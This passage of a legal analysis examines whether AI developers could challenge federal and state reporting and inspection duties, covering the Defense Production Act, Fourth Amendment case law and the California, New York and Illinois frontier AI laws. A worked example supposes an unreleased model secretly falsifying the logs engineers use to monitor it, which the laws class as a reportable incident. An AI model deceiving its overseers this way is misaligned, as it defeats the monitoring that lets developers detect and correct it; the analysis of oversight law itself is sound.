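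The agency also mishandled the public comments on its rule. At least three people had objected that tracking would violate their Fourth Amendment rights, but the agency treated this as a worry about confidential business data and promised to keep the data secret. All three judges agreed that it should have addressed the privacy objection. If a developer raises the Fourth Amendment when a federal agency proposes a reporting rule, and the agency fails to address it, a court may therefore set the rule aside even if the developer's constitutional claim would fail. This would not work against a duty imposed by statute, because legislatures don't have to answer public comments.

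The constitutional part of the opinion would help a developer less. Elrod was concerned that the government would know everywhere the owners went at sea, including on private outings. Requiring developers to continuously report how much computing power they use would reveal commercial information, but nothing comparable about anyone's private life.

### The exception for closely regulated industries

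Government lawyers could try to avoid *Patel* by arguing that AI development is a closely regulated industry. *New York v. Burger* (1987), a case about an automobile junkyard, allows officials to inspect a business in such an industry without a warrant or precompliance review if the inspections serve a substantial government interest, are necessary to the regulatory scheme, and are regular enough to stand in for a warrant. When it decided *Patel*, the U.S. Supreme Court had recognized only four such industries (liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards), and it refused to add hotels. Little's commentary on the 5–4 decision, *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required*, says the Court appeared to be narrowing the exception. The Fifth Circuit considers the history of warrantless searches in an industry, how extensively the law regulates it, whether other states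 have similar rules, and whether the industry would threaten the public if left unregulated. Frontier AI has no history of warrantless searches, and the first state laws aimed at it are very new. The government's best argument is that frontier AI is dangerous, since legislators passed these laws because they feared catastrophic harm. But Elrod treated danger as one factor among several, and the others mostly favor the developer for now. She also insisted on defining the industry narrowly, which could eventually help the government, because a court would look at the handful of companies that the frontier laws regulate rather than at software companies in general.

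### Features that make a demand unreasonable

Judges objected to four features in these cases, though no single demand had all of them:

- Officials decide whom to search and when. Los Angeles police could inspect any hotel as often as they liked, and Sotomayor held that the ordinance would have failed for this reason even if hotels had been closely regulated. A law can avoid the problem by setting a schedule, or by naming the events that trigger a demand.
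- The company faces punishment before it can get a ruling. This is a developer's most reliable argument, because it won *Patel* in the U.S. Supreme Court and the New Orleans case. It is also the easiest defect to repair. A legislature can add a right to object, and a state court can sometimes read one into the law.
- The government collects records in bulk or without an end date. Engelmayer's ruling is the main support for this objection. It would have little force against a yearly report on a few models, but considerably more against a demand for all of a developer's training logs or user data.
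- The government cannot explain why it needs the information. New York already had subpoenas that worked, and the fisheries agency already had trip reports. Under *Morton Salt*, relevance is normally enough, so this objection is unlikely to win a Fourth Amendment case by itself. It is stronger against a federal agency's rule, because the agency must also show that it weighed the costs and had good reasons for imposing them.

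## Could a developer resist reporting under the Defense Production Act?

No AI developer appears to have a reporting duty under the Defense Production Act today. President Trump revoked the order that created one, and the Act expires on December 11, 2026 unless Congress extends it. But a president could revive the duty without new legislation while the Act is in force, and Congress has renewed the Act dozens of times.

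A developer would probably lose if it argued that a quarterly report was an unreasonable search. It would have a better chance arguing that Congress never authorized the report, though it could easily lose on that too. The search claim becomes strong if officials want to inspect the developer's premises without a warrant.

### What section 705 allows

Congress passed the Act in 1950 to meet the industrial needs of the Korean War. Most of it is about production. For example, the President can lend companies money to expand or make them put government orders first. Section 705, codified at 50 U.S.C. 4555, lets the President collect the information needed to run these programs.

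The U.S. Code section *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* lets the President, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", require reports, make companies keep records, take sworn testimony, and inspect a company's records, premises and property. The information must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to enforce or administer the Act. In 2003 Congress added that this power covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense.

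Before officials use the power, someone with authority must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and the government must make sure that no federal "or other responsible agency" already has adequate data. This rule against duplication might help a developer more now than in 2024, because California's reports and federal testing already cover some of the same ground. A developer could argue that the government should use the existing data. The government would reply that those data are incomplete, and that section 705 requires the President to write regulations on duplication but does not expressly let a company refuse to answer.

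If a company asks for confidential treatment, officials may not publish or disclose its information unless the President decides that withholding it would harm the national defense. An official who willfully breaks this rule faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The rule gives companies reasonable protection against disclosure to competitors, but it is less clear that it stops one agency from passing a report to another. Until 1992, a separate paragraph in the same section expressly barred disclosure of old price-control records "to another Federal agency", with a few exceptions. The general rule has no such wording. The Corporate Transparency Act, by contrast, restricted which agencies could see ownership reports.

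The same maximum penalty applies to anyone who willfully fails to do what the section requires. A $10,000 fine is negligible for a frontier developer, but its executives would take the threat of prison seriously.

Whether a company can get a judge's ruling before it risks punishment depends on the form of the demand. If the company refuses a subpoena, the government can ask a federal court to order compliance, and the court can punish the company for contempt if it disobeys that order. The company can therefore raise its objections with a judge before it faces punishment, which amounts to precompliance review. If the President instead imposes a duty by regulation, section 705 provides no such review, and a willful failure to file is itself a crime. A developer that wanted a ruling first would have to sue before the filing deadline.

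### How the Biden administration used it

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose AI models powerful enough to pose serious risks to security, the economy, or public health and safety. The companies had to report their training plans, who held the model weights, and how they protected the training process and the weights from attack. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do something harmful. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster had to disclose its location and computing power.

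Until Commerce set its own thresholds, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

On January 29, 2024, the White House announced that Commerce had used the Act to require reports from developers of the most powerful AI systems, especially on their safety tests. Commerce did this with a survey, a tool it had long used to study defense suppliers. No developer appears to have challenged the survey in court, so judges have not had to decide whether section 705 covers AI safety reports.

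In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. A company would have had to notify the Bureau if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, or planned to carry one out within six months. It would also have had to report any computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second with networking faster than 300 gigabits per second. The notice for January to March would have been due on April 15.

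The Bureau would then have sent the company questions. The company would have had 30 days to answer, and seven days to answer any request for clarification. The proposal listed these topics:

- current and planned training, and how the company protects it from physical attacks and hackers
- who owns and holds the model weights, and how the company protects them
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company has done to make the model safer
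- other information about a model's safety and reliability, or about activities or risks that raise national security concerns

The Bureau thought that no more than 15 companies would meet the thresholds.

Commerce never finalized the rule. Three days after revoking Biden's order in January 2025, Trump told officials to review everything agencies had done under it. His administration has used the Act for other purposes, such as mineral and energy production, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The administration's 2026 order on testing models before release calls for a voluntary framework. Commerce can still send an individual company a mandatory survey under section 705, so a developer could receive a demand without a new rule.

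### When the Act expires

Most of the Act, including section 705, expires unless Congress renews it. Congress has done so at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). It has let the Act lapse at least twice in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025. Since the second lapse, Congress has passed only short extensions, first to January 30, 2026 and then to September 30.

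Section 2004 of H.R. 6500, a stopgap funding law, moved the Act's expiry date from September 30 to December 11, 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). The President signed the law on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

Congress does not appear to have extended the Act since then. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reported on November 30 that lawmakers were discussing another stopgap lasting until February or March. KFBK News Radio's *Congress Faces Gov't Shutdown Deadline On Dec 11th* (2026) reported that they still had to meet the December 11 funding deadline as of December 6. A new funding law would extend the Defense Production Act only if Congress included a provision to do so, as it did in September.

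Even if the Act lapsed, a developer could not safely ignore a demand. Section 705 lets the President use its powers while the Act is in effect and for two years afterwards, but the expiry clause ends section 705 along with most of the Act. A developer would argue that the two extra years end with the section that grants them. The government would answer that this reading makes the two-year provision pointless, and courts try to avoid such readings.

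The government's reading is probably stronger for work begun before a lapse, such as checking what a company did with a federal loan. The government would have more trouble starting a new AI reporting program after a lapse, because section 705 covers information needed to administer the Act, and little of the Act would be left to administer. Even after a lapse, the government can still prosecute a company under section 706 for refusing a demand while the Act was in force.

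### What Congress may change

The DPA Modernization Act, H.R. 7688, would extend the expiring provisions to September 30, 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April 2026, but no senator had introduced a matching bill by mid-August, according to the Congressional Research Service. The bill would raise the maximum fine for withholding information from $10,000 to $100,000, which would still be small for a frontier developer, and would make the same increase for officials who disclose confidential information.

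H.R. 7688 would also bar the President from using section 705 to get sensitive personal information, meaning information that could seriously harm or embarrass someone if it leaked. The ban would have little effect on reports about a model's safety, but it could stop officials from demanding users' private conversations with a chatbot.

In July 2026 the House added a renewal through 2031 to its annual defense bill. The bill passed 216–212 (Defense Daily, *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*) but was stalled in the Senate at the time of reporting (Breaking Defense, *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate*, 2026).

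In June, the sponsor of H.R. 7688 drafted an amendment to the defense bill (House Rules Committee, 2026). One of its changes would matter more to a developer than the higher fines. It would delete the words "or appropriate, in his discretion" from section 705, so that the President could demand only information necessary to enforce or administer the Act. A judge would then have more reason to ask whether the government needed each answer.

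The amendment would also require anyone challenging an action under the Act to sue directly in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. A developer could no longer choose a court in the Fifth Circuit, which ruled for the charter-boat captains. It could probably still raise its objections in another court if the government sued first, because it would be the defendant.

### A quarterly report under the *Morton Salt* test

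If a future administration adopted the 2024 proposal unchanged while the Act was in force, a developer that decided in March to start a training run above the threshold in June would have to notify the Bureau by April 15 and then answer questions. Under the *Morton Salt* test, a court would ask whether the demand was within the Bureau's authority, definite enough, and relevant to a proper inquiry. We leave aside for now whether section 705 covers AI reports at all.

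The notice itself would easily pass. The threshold is a number, and the developer knows whether it is planning the run. The Bureau can hardly study the industry without knowing who is building the largest models. Reporting computing clusters would pass for the same reasons, although a company might reasonably worry about revealing their locations.

Questions about how a developer protects its model weights would probably pass too. If the armed forces depend on a model, a foreign government's ability to steal it affects whether American industry can support the national defense. The developer would mainly worry that a detailed description of its security would help anyone who broke into the Bureau's computers, but that risk doesn't make the questions irrelevant or indefinite. Following *Morton Salt*, the developer should first ask for reasonable terms, such as letting officials read the details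 in a secure room instead of sending them by email.

Red-team results are more open to dispute because developers test for so many things. Whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon is clearly related to homeland security, which the Act counts as part of national defense, but whether it flatters its users is not. If the Bureau asked for every test result, the developer could object to the irrelevant ones, but a court would probably let officials see anything with a plausible connection to security. The developer could not complain that it had to run experiments for the government, because the proposal asked for test results but did not itself order new tests.

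The last topic, other information about safety or national security risks, gives a developer its best chance to resist. A broad heading does not make the whole rule too indefinite, because the company has to answer only the questions officials send. But each of those questions would have to pass the test. A request to describe every risk a model might pose to national security would leave an honest developer unsure when it had finished answering.

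A developer has seven days to answer a follow-up question, which leaves little time to go to court first, and willfully refusing to answer is a crime. The developer could therefore credibly argue that it was entitled to precompliance review, though the Bureau could fix the problem by issuing a subpoena to any company that refused.

The likely result is that the duty would survive a facial challenge and a developer might get some questions narrowed or dropped.

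### An inspection under the same section

Suppose the Bureau doubted the developer's account of its security and sent inspectors to the data center where the developer kept the weights. Section 705 expressly covers "premises or property", the inspection's purpose is clear, and the building's security is relevant. If *Morton Salt* were the only test, the inspection would pass about as easily as the report.

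But *Morton Salt* concerns information that a company hands over. Under *See* and *Barlow's*, officials normally need consent or a warrant to enter the non-public parts of a business. AI development probably doesn't fall within the exception for closely regulated industries. Section 705 does not mention warrants. The developer could refuse to let inspectors in until they get one. If prosecutors then charged an executive with willfully refusing, the executive could raise the Fourth Amendment as a defense, as the defendant in *See* did.

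A court would probably not strike down the inspection power. It could read section 705 as allowing inspections only when officials follow the Fourth Amendment, much as the Supreme Court read the tax statute in *G. M. Leasing*. Officials would then need a warrant from a judge, which isn't very hard to get. Under *Barlow's*, they can get an administrative warrant without evidence that the company has broken the law, for example by showing that they chose the site under a neutral inspection plan.

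The government could also ask a court to order compliance under section 706, which covers violations of any part of the Act. The court-order provision in section 705 mentions only testimony and documents. A proper hearing on the order would count as precompliance review.

A developer could therefore delay an inspection and get a judge to limit which rooms and systems the inspectors saw, but it probably could not keep them out permanently.

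### Did Congress authorize AI reporting at all?

Critics of the Biden order made the more basic objection that the Defense Production Act is not an AI safety law. A developer that won this argument would also overcome the main obstacle to its search claim, because authority is one of the *Morton Salt* conditions. But it wouldn't need that claim, since an agency can't enforce a demand that Congress never authorized.

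Critics can first argue that the reporting requirement doesn't fit the purpose of section 705. That section lets the President get information needed to enforce or administer the Act, which is meant to ensure that industry can supply the country's defense. Commerce largely wanted to know whether companies' models were dangerous, which looks more like regulating the safety of a commercial product than securing defense supplies. It was not ordering models from the companies it surveyed or financing their production.

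The 2003 sentence on industry studies doesn't fully resolve this. A study usually ends, while the proposed reports would have continued every quarter for as long as a company trained large models. A study of industrial capabilities would naturally cover how much computing power the country has, but it is a stretch to say it would cover whether a chatbot will explain how to grow a pathogen.

Two recent Supreme Court decisions help the critics. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court required clear authorization from Congress before an agency could claim a power of vast economic and political significance. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading.

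Critics also worry that the government's argument has no clear limit. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) objects that presidents of both parties have stretched the idea of national defense to turn a law for wartime mobilization into a general economic tool. His main concern is subsidies, but the objection applies to reports too. Almost every large industry matters to national defense in some way, so a president who could demand regular safety reports from AI companies could perhaps demand them from carmakers or hospitals.

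Defenders of the reporting duty can point first to the statute's text, which gives the President discretion to decide what information is appropriate. *Loper Bright* allows Congress to delegate that kind of discretion. Congress also wrote that the power "includes" industry studies, which suggests that studies are one example of what it covers.

In its 2024 proposal, the Bureau argued that military equipment, intelligence systems and cybersecurity software increasingly depend on advanced models, so the government needs to know whether companies can supply models that are safe and reliable. That argument seems right, though limited, because a model that an enemy can steal or manipulate is a poor defense supply, just as ammunition that misfires is. The government can also argue that the reporting requirement is too modest to need the clear authorization that *West Virginia* demanded, since it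 would cover at most 15 companies and would not stop any of them from training or releasing a model.

Section 705 does not require an emergency, and Commerce has surveyed defense suppliers in peacetime for decades. Some critics stressed that the country was at peace and that Biden had declared no AI emergency under the Act, which is probably their weakest argument. The Act's definition of national defense, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, already covers energy production, homeland security, space, and the protection of critical infrastructure. Congress itself broadened the definition, adding emergency preparedness in 1994 and critical infrastructure in 2003.

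H.R. 7688 would let presidents prioritize government orders only during a declared emergency or disaster, but would not place that condition on their power to collect information. An unpassed bill is weak evidence of what the current law means, though this one is consistent with the statute's text.

A court might well judge the reporting requirements differently by subject. The government's authority is strongest for facts about computing capacity, ownership and security, which describe what the industry can supply and whether the supply is safe from enemies. It is weaker for red-team results, especially from models that no defense agency uses, and weakest for open-ended questions about safety. A president could strengthen the case for requiring red-team results and safety answers by tying them to models the government buys.

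For a developer, the statutory argument has two advantages over the search claim. Judges generally prefer to decide a case on a statute if that lets them avoid a constitutional question, as the Fifth Circuit did for the charter-boat captains. A statutory win could also invalidate the whole reporting rule, while a search claim would probably only narrow some questions. But unlike a Fourth Amendment ruling, a statutory win would not bind Congress. Congress could add a sentence authorizing AI reporting the next time it renewed the Act, which it has lately been doing every few months.

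## Are the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws open to a search challenge?

An unreasonable-search challenge to any of these three laws as written would probably fail. The laws mainly require developers to write documents for the public or a state office, and they don't let officials enter developers' premises. A developer would have a stronger claim against a demand that followed a filing, such as one for the logs behind an incident report. Even then, officials would usually have to rely on older state laws that let a company object before a judge.

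### What the three laws require

California's law came first, and the other two states copied much of it. Its definitions, which appear in AGORA's unofficial copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), reappear almost word for word in a bill from the New York State Senate (2026) and in the Illinois General Assembly's SB 315, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment on March 27, 2026. The amendment replaced the original text with one much closer to California's.

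All three laws apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting affiliates.

The laws target catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evades human control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

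| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, but 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Who is covered | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same as California |
| Published | Safety framework, report on each new model | Same | Same, plus audit findings |
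| Sent to the state in confidence | Incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use | Same | Same |
| Registration | None | Every two years, with owners' names | Every year, with owners' names |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Same as New York |
| Records to keep | Unredacted text of published documents, for five years | Same | Same, and audit reports for longer |
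| Power to demand more | None in the law | Office can add reporting duties and decide what registration covers | Agency decides what registration covers and can ask for the redacted audit report |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

The state attorney general has to sue to collect these penalties, and can collect them only from a large developer. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still report incidents, but none of the three laws penalizes it for failing to do so. The smaller company might so struggle to convince a court that it needs protection from the reporting duty.

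### Published documents

A safety framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it manages the risks of models that only its own staff use. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

The developer must also publish a report by the time it releases a new model. Most of the required contents are basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results.

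These publication duties raise a free speech question more than a search question. Officials learn only what the developer publishes. The developer can also redact what it needs to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. Even if a court treated compelled publication as a search, this right to redact would be good evidence that the search was reasonable.

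California's legislators noted in SB 53 that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. This makes it harder for the developers to argue that the law exposes something they had kept private, though they didn't give up any rights by publishing. A developer could fairly reply that it used to choose what to include and now risks a penalty for leaving out a topic, but that complaint is about compelled speech rather than a search.

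Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the frameworks and model reports required by the two states identical, but the wording differs slightly. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A New York official would therefore have a slightly better case for asking a developer to expand a framework the official found too general.

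Frameworks also affect what the state can ask for later. All three laws penalize a large developer that breaks its own framework, and nobody can check compliance from the published text alone. Suppose a framework requires two senior managers to approve every release, and the attorney general suspects that only one approved a particular release. The approval records would clearly be relevant under the *Morton Salt* test because the developer promised two approvals. The state can reasonably demand more internal records when a developer's promises are more specific.

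### Risk summaries

Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. In New York and Illinois, the state must agree to that schedule.

These summaries fit the reporting cases fairly well. A statute authorizes them, and they are plainly relevant to the danger legislators had in mind. They are less clearly defined than a bank's report of a cash transaction, but the developer writes them itself, and none of the laws sets a minimum level of detail. The laws also require only summaries of assessments the developer has made, but a developer can't easily avoid the duty by assessing nothing, because its framework must describe how it assesses and manages risks from internal use.

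Confidentiality is weakest in New York. California and Illinois limit access to the risk summaries to staff with a specific need to know. They expressly let officials share incident reports with other parts of government, but have no such provision for the summaries. New York's office can share both. California and Illinois officials must "strongly consider" trade secrets and security before sharing a report, while New York's office "may consider" them "at its discretion".

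New York's bill also seems to contain a drafting mistake. It exempts from public-records requests any risk assessments reported under section 1421, but the duty to report them is in section 1422. A judge would probably read the exemption as legislators intended, but a developer could still reasonably ask the office to confirm that its summaries are exempt before filing them.

States may eventually pool these documents. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that they could exchange confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. If New York obtained a report lawfully, an official from another state who read it on that platform probably would not be conducting a new search. A developer that defeated a reporting duty in one state might therefore gain little.

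### Registration

New York and Illinois also require large developers to register. New York's Department of Financial Services has opened registration, and the state's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on November 17, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires a developer to give its names, addresses and three points of contact. A privately held developer must also list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or did in the previous five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the developer must list only those who own at least 50 percent. Illinois has the same rules.

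The closest comparison is the Corporate Transparency Act. The state laws can reach more people because they also cover past owners and set a much lower ownership threshold for private companies. However, they don't mention birth dates or identity documents. A court that followed the Eleventh Circuit would almost certainly uphold these registrations too.

But the states' confidentiality rules are less complete. Each state must publish a list of registered developers without their contacts' details, but neither expressly promises to keep the owners' names secret. This gap probably isn't fatal, since the Eleventh Circuit's ruling didn't seem to depend on confidentiality.

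The state office can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to register, but only after notice and a hearing. The penalty can build up in the meantime, so a developer that disputed a question on the form for 100 days and lost could owe $100,000, which is trivial for a company this size.

A ban on operating would be far more serious. Both states prohibit a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model there without a current registration. New York's office can also require "all the information required by the office", a phrase with no obvious limit. If officials added an intrusive question and tried to bar a developer from operating for refusing to answer, the developer would have a serious argument for precompliance review.

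### When officials want more

SB 53 contains no subpoena power, inspection power or duty to answer follow-up questions. It requires developers to keep the unredacted versions of their published documents for five years, but doesn't specify who may ask to see them. The New York and Illinois laws have the same gap. All three laws therefore require developers to keep records, but none imposes the duty that the motel operators challenged in *Patel*, which was to show their records on demand.

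The new laws leave general investigative law in place, so officials can use it for what the new laws don't cover. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026) shows that New York's duties add to those under other laws and don't limit existing remedies. California and Illinois use nearly the same language.

California's Government Code, starting at section 11180, lets state department heads, including the attorney general, subpoena records on matters within their jurisdiction. If a company refuses, the department has to ask a court to order compliance, and the company risks contempt only if it disobeys that order. The California Supreme Court upheld this system in *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), applying much the same test as *Morton Salt*.

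New York's attorney general can issue subpoenas under section 63(12) of the Executive Law when investigating a business for repeated or persistent illegality. A business that receives one can ask a judge to cancel or narrow it. Illinois's attorney general has subpoena powers under the state's consumer fraud law, but SB 315 doesn't appear to make violations of its own terms a form of consumer fraud. The attorney general might therefore need to suspect some deception, such as a false statement about a model's safety, before using those powers.

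A claim based on *Patel* would probably fail in California and New York, because a court can hear a developer's objections to a subpoena before punishing the developer for refusing to comply. The developer could still argue that a particular subpoena was too broad.

A dispute over redactions could reach court in another way. The developer first decides what it needs to remove. If the attorney general thinks it removed too much, the state can sue, arguing that the published document doesn't comply with the law. A judge could then read the unredacted version privately and rule on the redactions, which is about as much review as the Fourth Amendment could require.

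Unlike California's office, New York's can consider additional reporting or publication requirements under section 1429, including requirements for information about what happened after a critical safety incident. The section doesn't say how a developer could contest a particular demand. If the office required all developers to fill in the same form each year, they could sue before the first deadline, and a court would probably treat the form like any other report. A rule that gave a developer 48 hours to answer any question an official sent would be much closer to the Los Angeles ordinance.

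Illinois officials can ask for a private auditor's report on a developer, but the developer can redact it first. The law also exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public-records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps through subpoenas.

The states may sometimes get information without demanding it from developers. California and Illinois protect employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general. When an employee volunteers information, the government normally hasn't searched the employer.

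### A worked example

Suppose staff at a San Francisco developer, both there and in its New York office, use an unreleased model to write code. At 9 a.m. on Monday, January 11, 2027, engineers discover that the model has been falsifying the logs they use to monitor it. Nobody was testing it for such behavior. That morning, the engineers conclude that the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, although nobody has been hurt or is in immediate danger.

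In both states, a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The other three kinds of incident require actual harm. For example, the theft of model weights would not trigger a report if nobody was injured as a result.

The developer has to report to New York by 9 a.m. on Thursday, January 14, and to California by January 26. Both states want the same four things:

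- the date of the incident
- why it counts as a critical safety incident
- a short and plain statement of what happened
- whether the incident involved internal use of the model

The developer could cover all of this in a page. It doesn't have to attach the logs, the staff's conversations with the model, or any code or model weights. The right to redact covers only documents the developer publishes, so the developer has no express right to black out parts of this report. It hardly needs one, because it chooses how much technical detail to put in a short statement. For example, it could say that the model altered monitoring records without explaining exactly how.

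The developer could not dismiss the episode as a logging error. Both states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

Three days may not be enough to find out what happened, but the developer can say what it doesn't know and amend the report later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes a related assurance from the governor's signing memo that, if someone unconnected with the developer had modified the model, the developer's report could describe the limits of its knowledge. The 2026 bill doesn't include that assurance, but it doesn't stop a developer from disclosing uncertainty.

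The developer would have trouble basing a search claim on the report itself. It could ask for an emergency order before Thursday, but it would have to explain why it was unreasonable to ask for a few facts about a dangerous incident. It could also refuse to file, wait for New York to sue, and cite Judge Higginson's view that review during a penalty suit comes too late. New York would reply that the developer had known about the reporting duty for months and could have challenged it earlier.

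Suppose that on Friday a New York official emails the developer's registered contact and asks for all the model's logs since it was trained. The contact is responsible for receiving inquiries, but the law doesn't expressly require an answer. If the developer declined, officials would probably need a subpoena, which the developer could challenge as an unreasonable search. The logs could contain source code and months of unrelated work, so the developer could offer those from the weeks around the incident and ask a judge to block the rest. It would probably have to hand over the relevant logs.

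California's longer deadline gives the developer little extra secrecy, because New York can pass its report to other governments before January 26.

### Do safety reports reveal too much?

The developer's best argument is that safety reports reveal far more than ownership data does. A summary of internal risks might reveal that the company has an undisclosed model, that the model can break into computer systems, and that its safeguards sometimes fail.

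The developer could add that the duty never ends. On the usual schedule, it would send twelve risk summaries a year to the three states, and a breach at any of them could expose the developer's secrets. Given Judge Engelmayer's ruling for Airbnb, the developer would have a respectable argument that the states are conducting searches and must justify them.

The states' reply is stronger, at least for the laws as written. The laws require a summary written by the developer, not its test data. They exempt that summary from public-records requests and impose the same duty on every large developer. The attorney general must go to court to collect a penalty for withholding a summary. Information about dangerous models is sensitive largely because of the danger, which also makes the information relevant under *Morton Salt*.

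A facial challenge would be especially difficult because some summaries will contain little sensitive information. A developer that has tested an internal model and found no serious risk can say so briefly. A challenge could become stronger if New York used its rulemaking power to demand raw test results, or if officials rejected summaries until developers added technical details.

If a developer successfully challenged one duty, the others would probably remain in force. The California and New York laws each include a severability clause, which is meant to preserve the rest of a law if a court strikes down part of it.

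### Lawsuits so far

As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. Two of the laws have not taken effect, and developers may see little reason to challenge requirements similar to what many of them already do.

Elon Musk's AI company xAI has challenged other state laws. It sued over California's AB 2013, a law on training data, and on April 9, 2026, it sued over Colorado's AI Act (Simpson, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). The California suit relies on free speech and the protection of trade secrets as property (Sokhansanj, *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, 2026). It had reached the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, by July 2026, when the Knight Institute filed a brief supporting transparency (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill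 all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts worry a ruling there could undermine other AI transparency laws. The published frameworks would be more exposed to such a ruling than the confidential reports.

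## Is it a government search when a private auditor or cloud provider does the looking?

The Fourth Amendment limits only the government. If a competitor goes through a company's files, that may be a crime, but it isn't an unconstitutional search. The amendment does apply to a private party's search when officials require it, or direct it closely enough that courts treat the private party as a government agent.

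From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to open their records to private auditors. A developer could plausibly argue that this is a government search, but a court would probably find the search reasonable. In 2024, the federal government proposed making cloud companies report on customers who train large models. It can probably demand basic usage figures, but a law that forced cloud companies to read customers' encrypted data would be much easier to challenge.

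### When a private party acts for the government

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Assn.* (1989). Federal regulators had evidence that drugs and alcohol contributed to train accidents, so they required railroads to take blood and urine samples from crews after major accidents. The regulations also allowed, but did not require, breath and urine tests in other situations, such as after an employee broke certain safety rules. Railway unions challenged both the required and the optional tests.

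The Court held that a railroad carrying out the compulsory tests was a government agent, because the law left it no choice. The optional tests were a harder question, but the Court held that the Fourth Amendment applied to them too, because the government had encouraged, endorsed and participated in them. The rules overrode state laws and union contracts that might have prevented the tests, and gave regulators a right to some of the results.

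The Supreme Court has not set out one test for every case, and Lu describes the tests that federal appeals courts use instead. The Fifth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits ask whether the government knew of the search and went along with it, and whether the private party meant to help the government or serve its own ends. The First Circuit also weighs how much control officials had. In the Sixth and Eighth Circuits, a private search counts as a government search if the private party performed a public function, the government compelled the search, or the two cooperated closely.

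Many recent cases concern technology companies that scan users' files for child sexual abuse images. Federal law requires companies to report any such images they find but doesn't require them to look. The Sixth Circuit therefore held in 2020 that Google was not a government agent when it compared users' files with known images. The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, accepted Facebook's statement that it had its own business reasons for monitoring its platform.

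### What the Illinois audit involves

The statute the Illinois General Assembly passed requires a large frontier developer to hire an auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028 or 90 days after the developer first meets the revenue threshold, whichever is later. The developer picks and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the results. The auditor must have access to technical experts in frontier model safety.

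Skadden describes the audit as covering all the developer's obligations under the law, but the text limits it to section 10. That section covers the safety framework, the reports on new models and the summaries of internal risk, but not incident reports, registration or whistleblower protections. The audit could still be extensive, because the auditor has to check that the developer follows its own framework, including any promises about protecting model weights.

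The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The law doesn't mention access to model weights or a right to test models, and a developer could argue that an auditor checking compliance needs neither. The developer can also make the auditor read documents on the developer's premises, forbid note-taking and copying, and require confidentiality.

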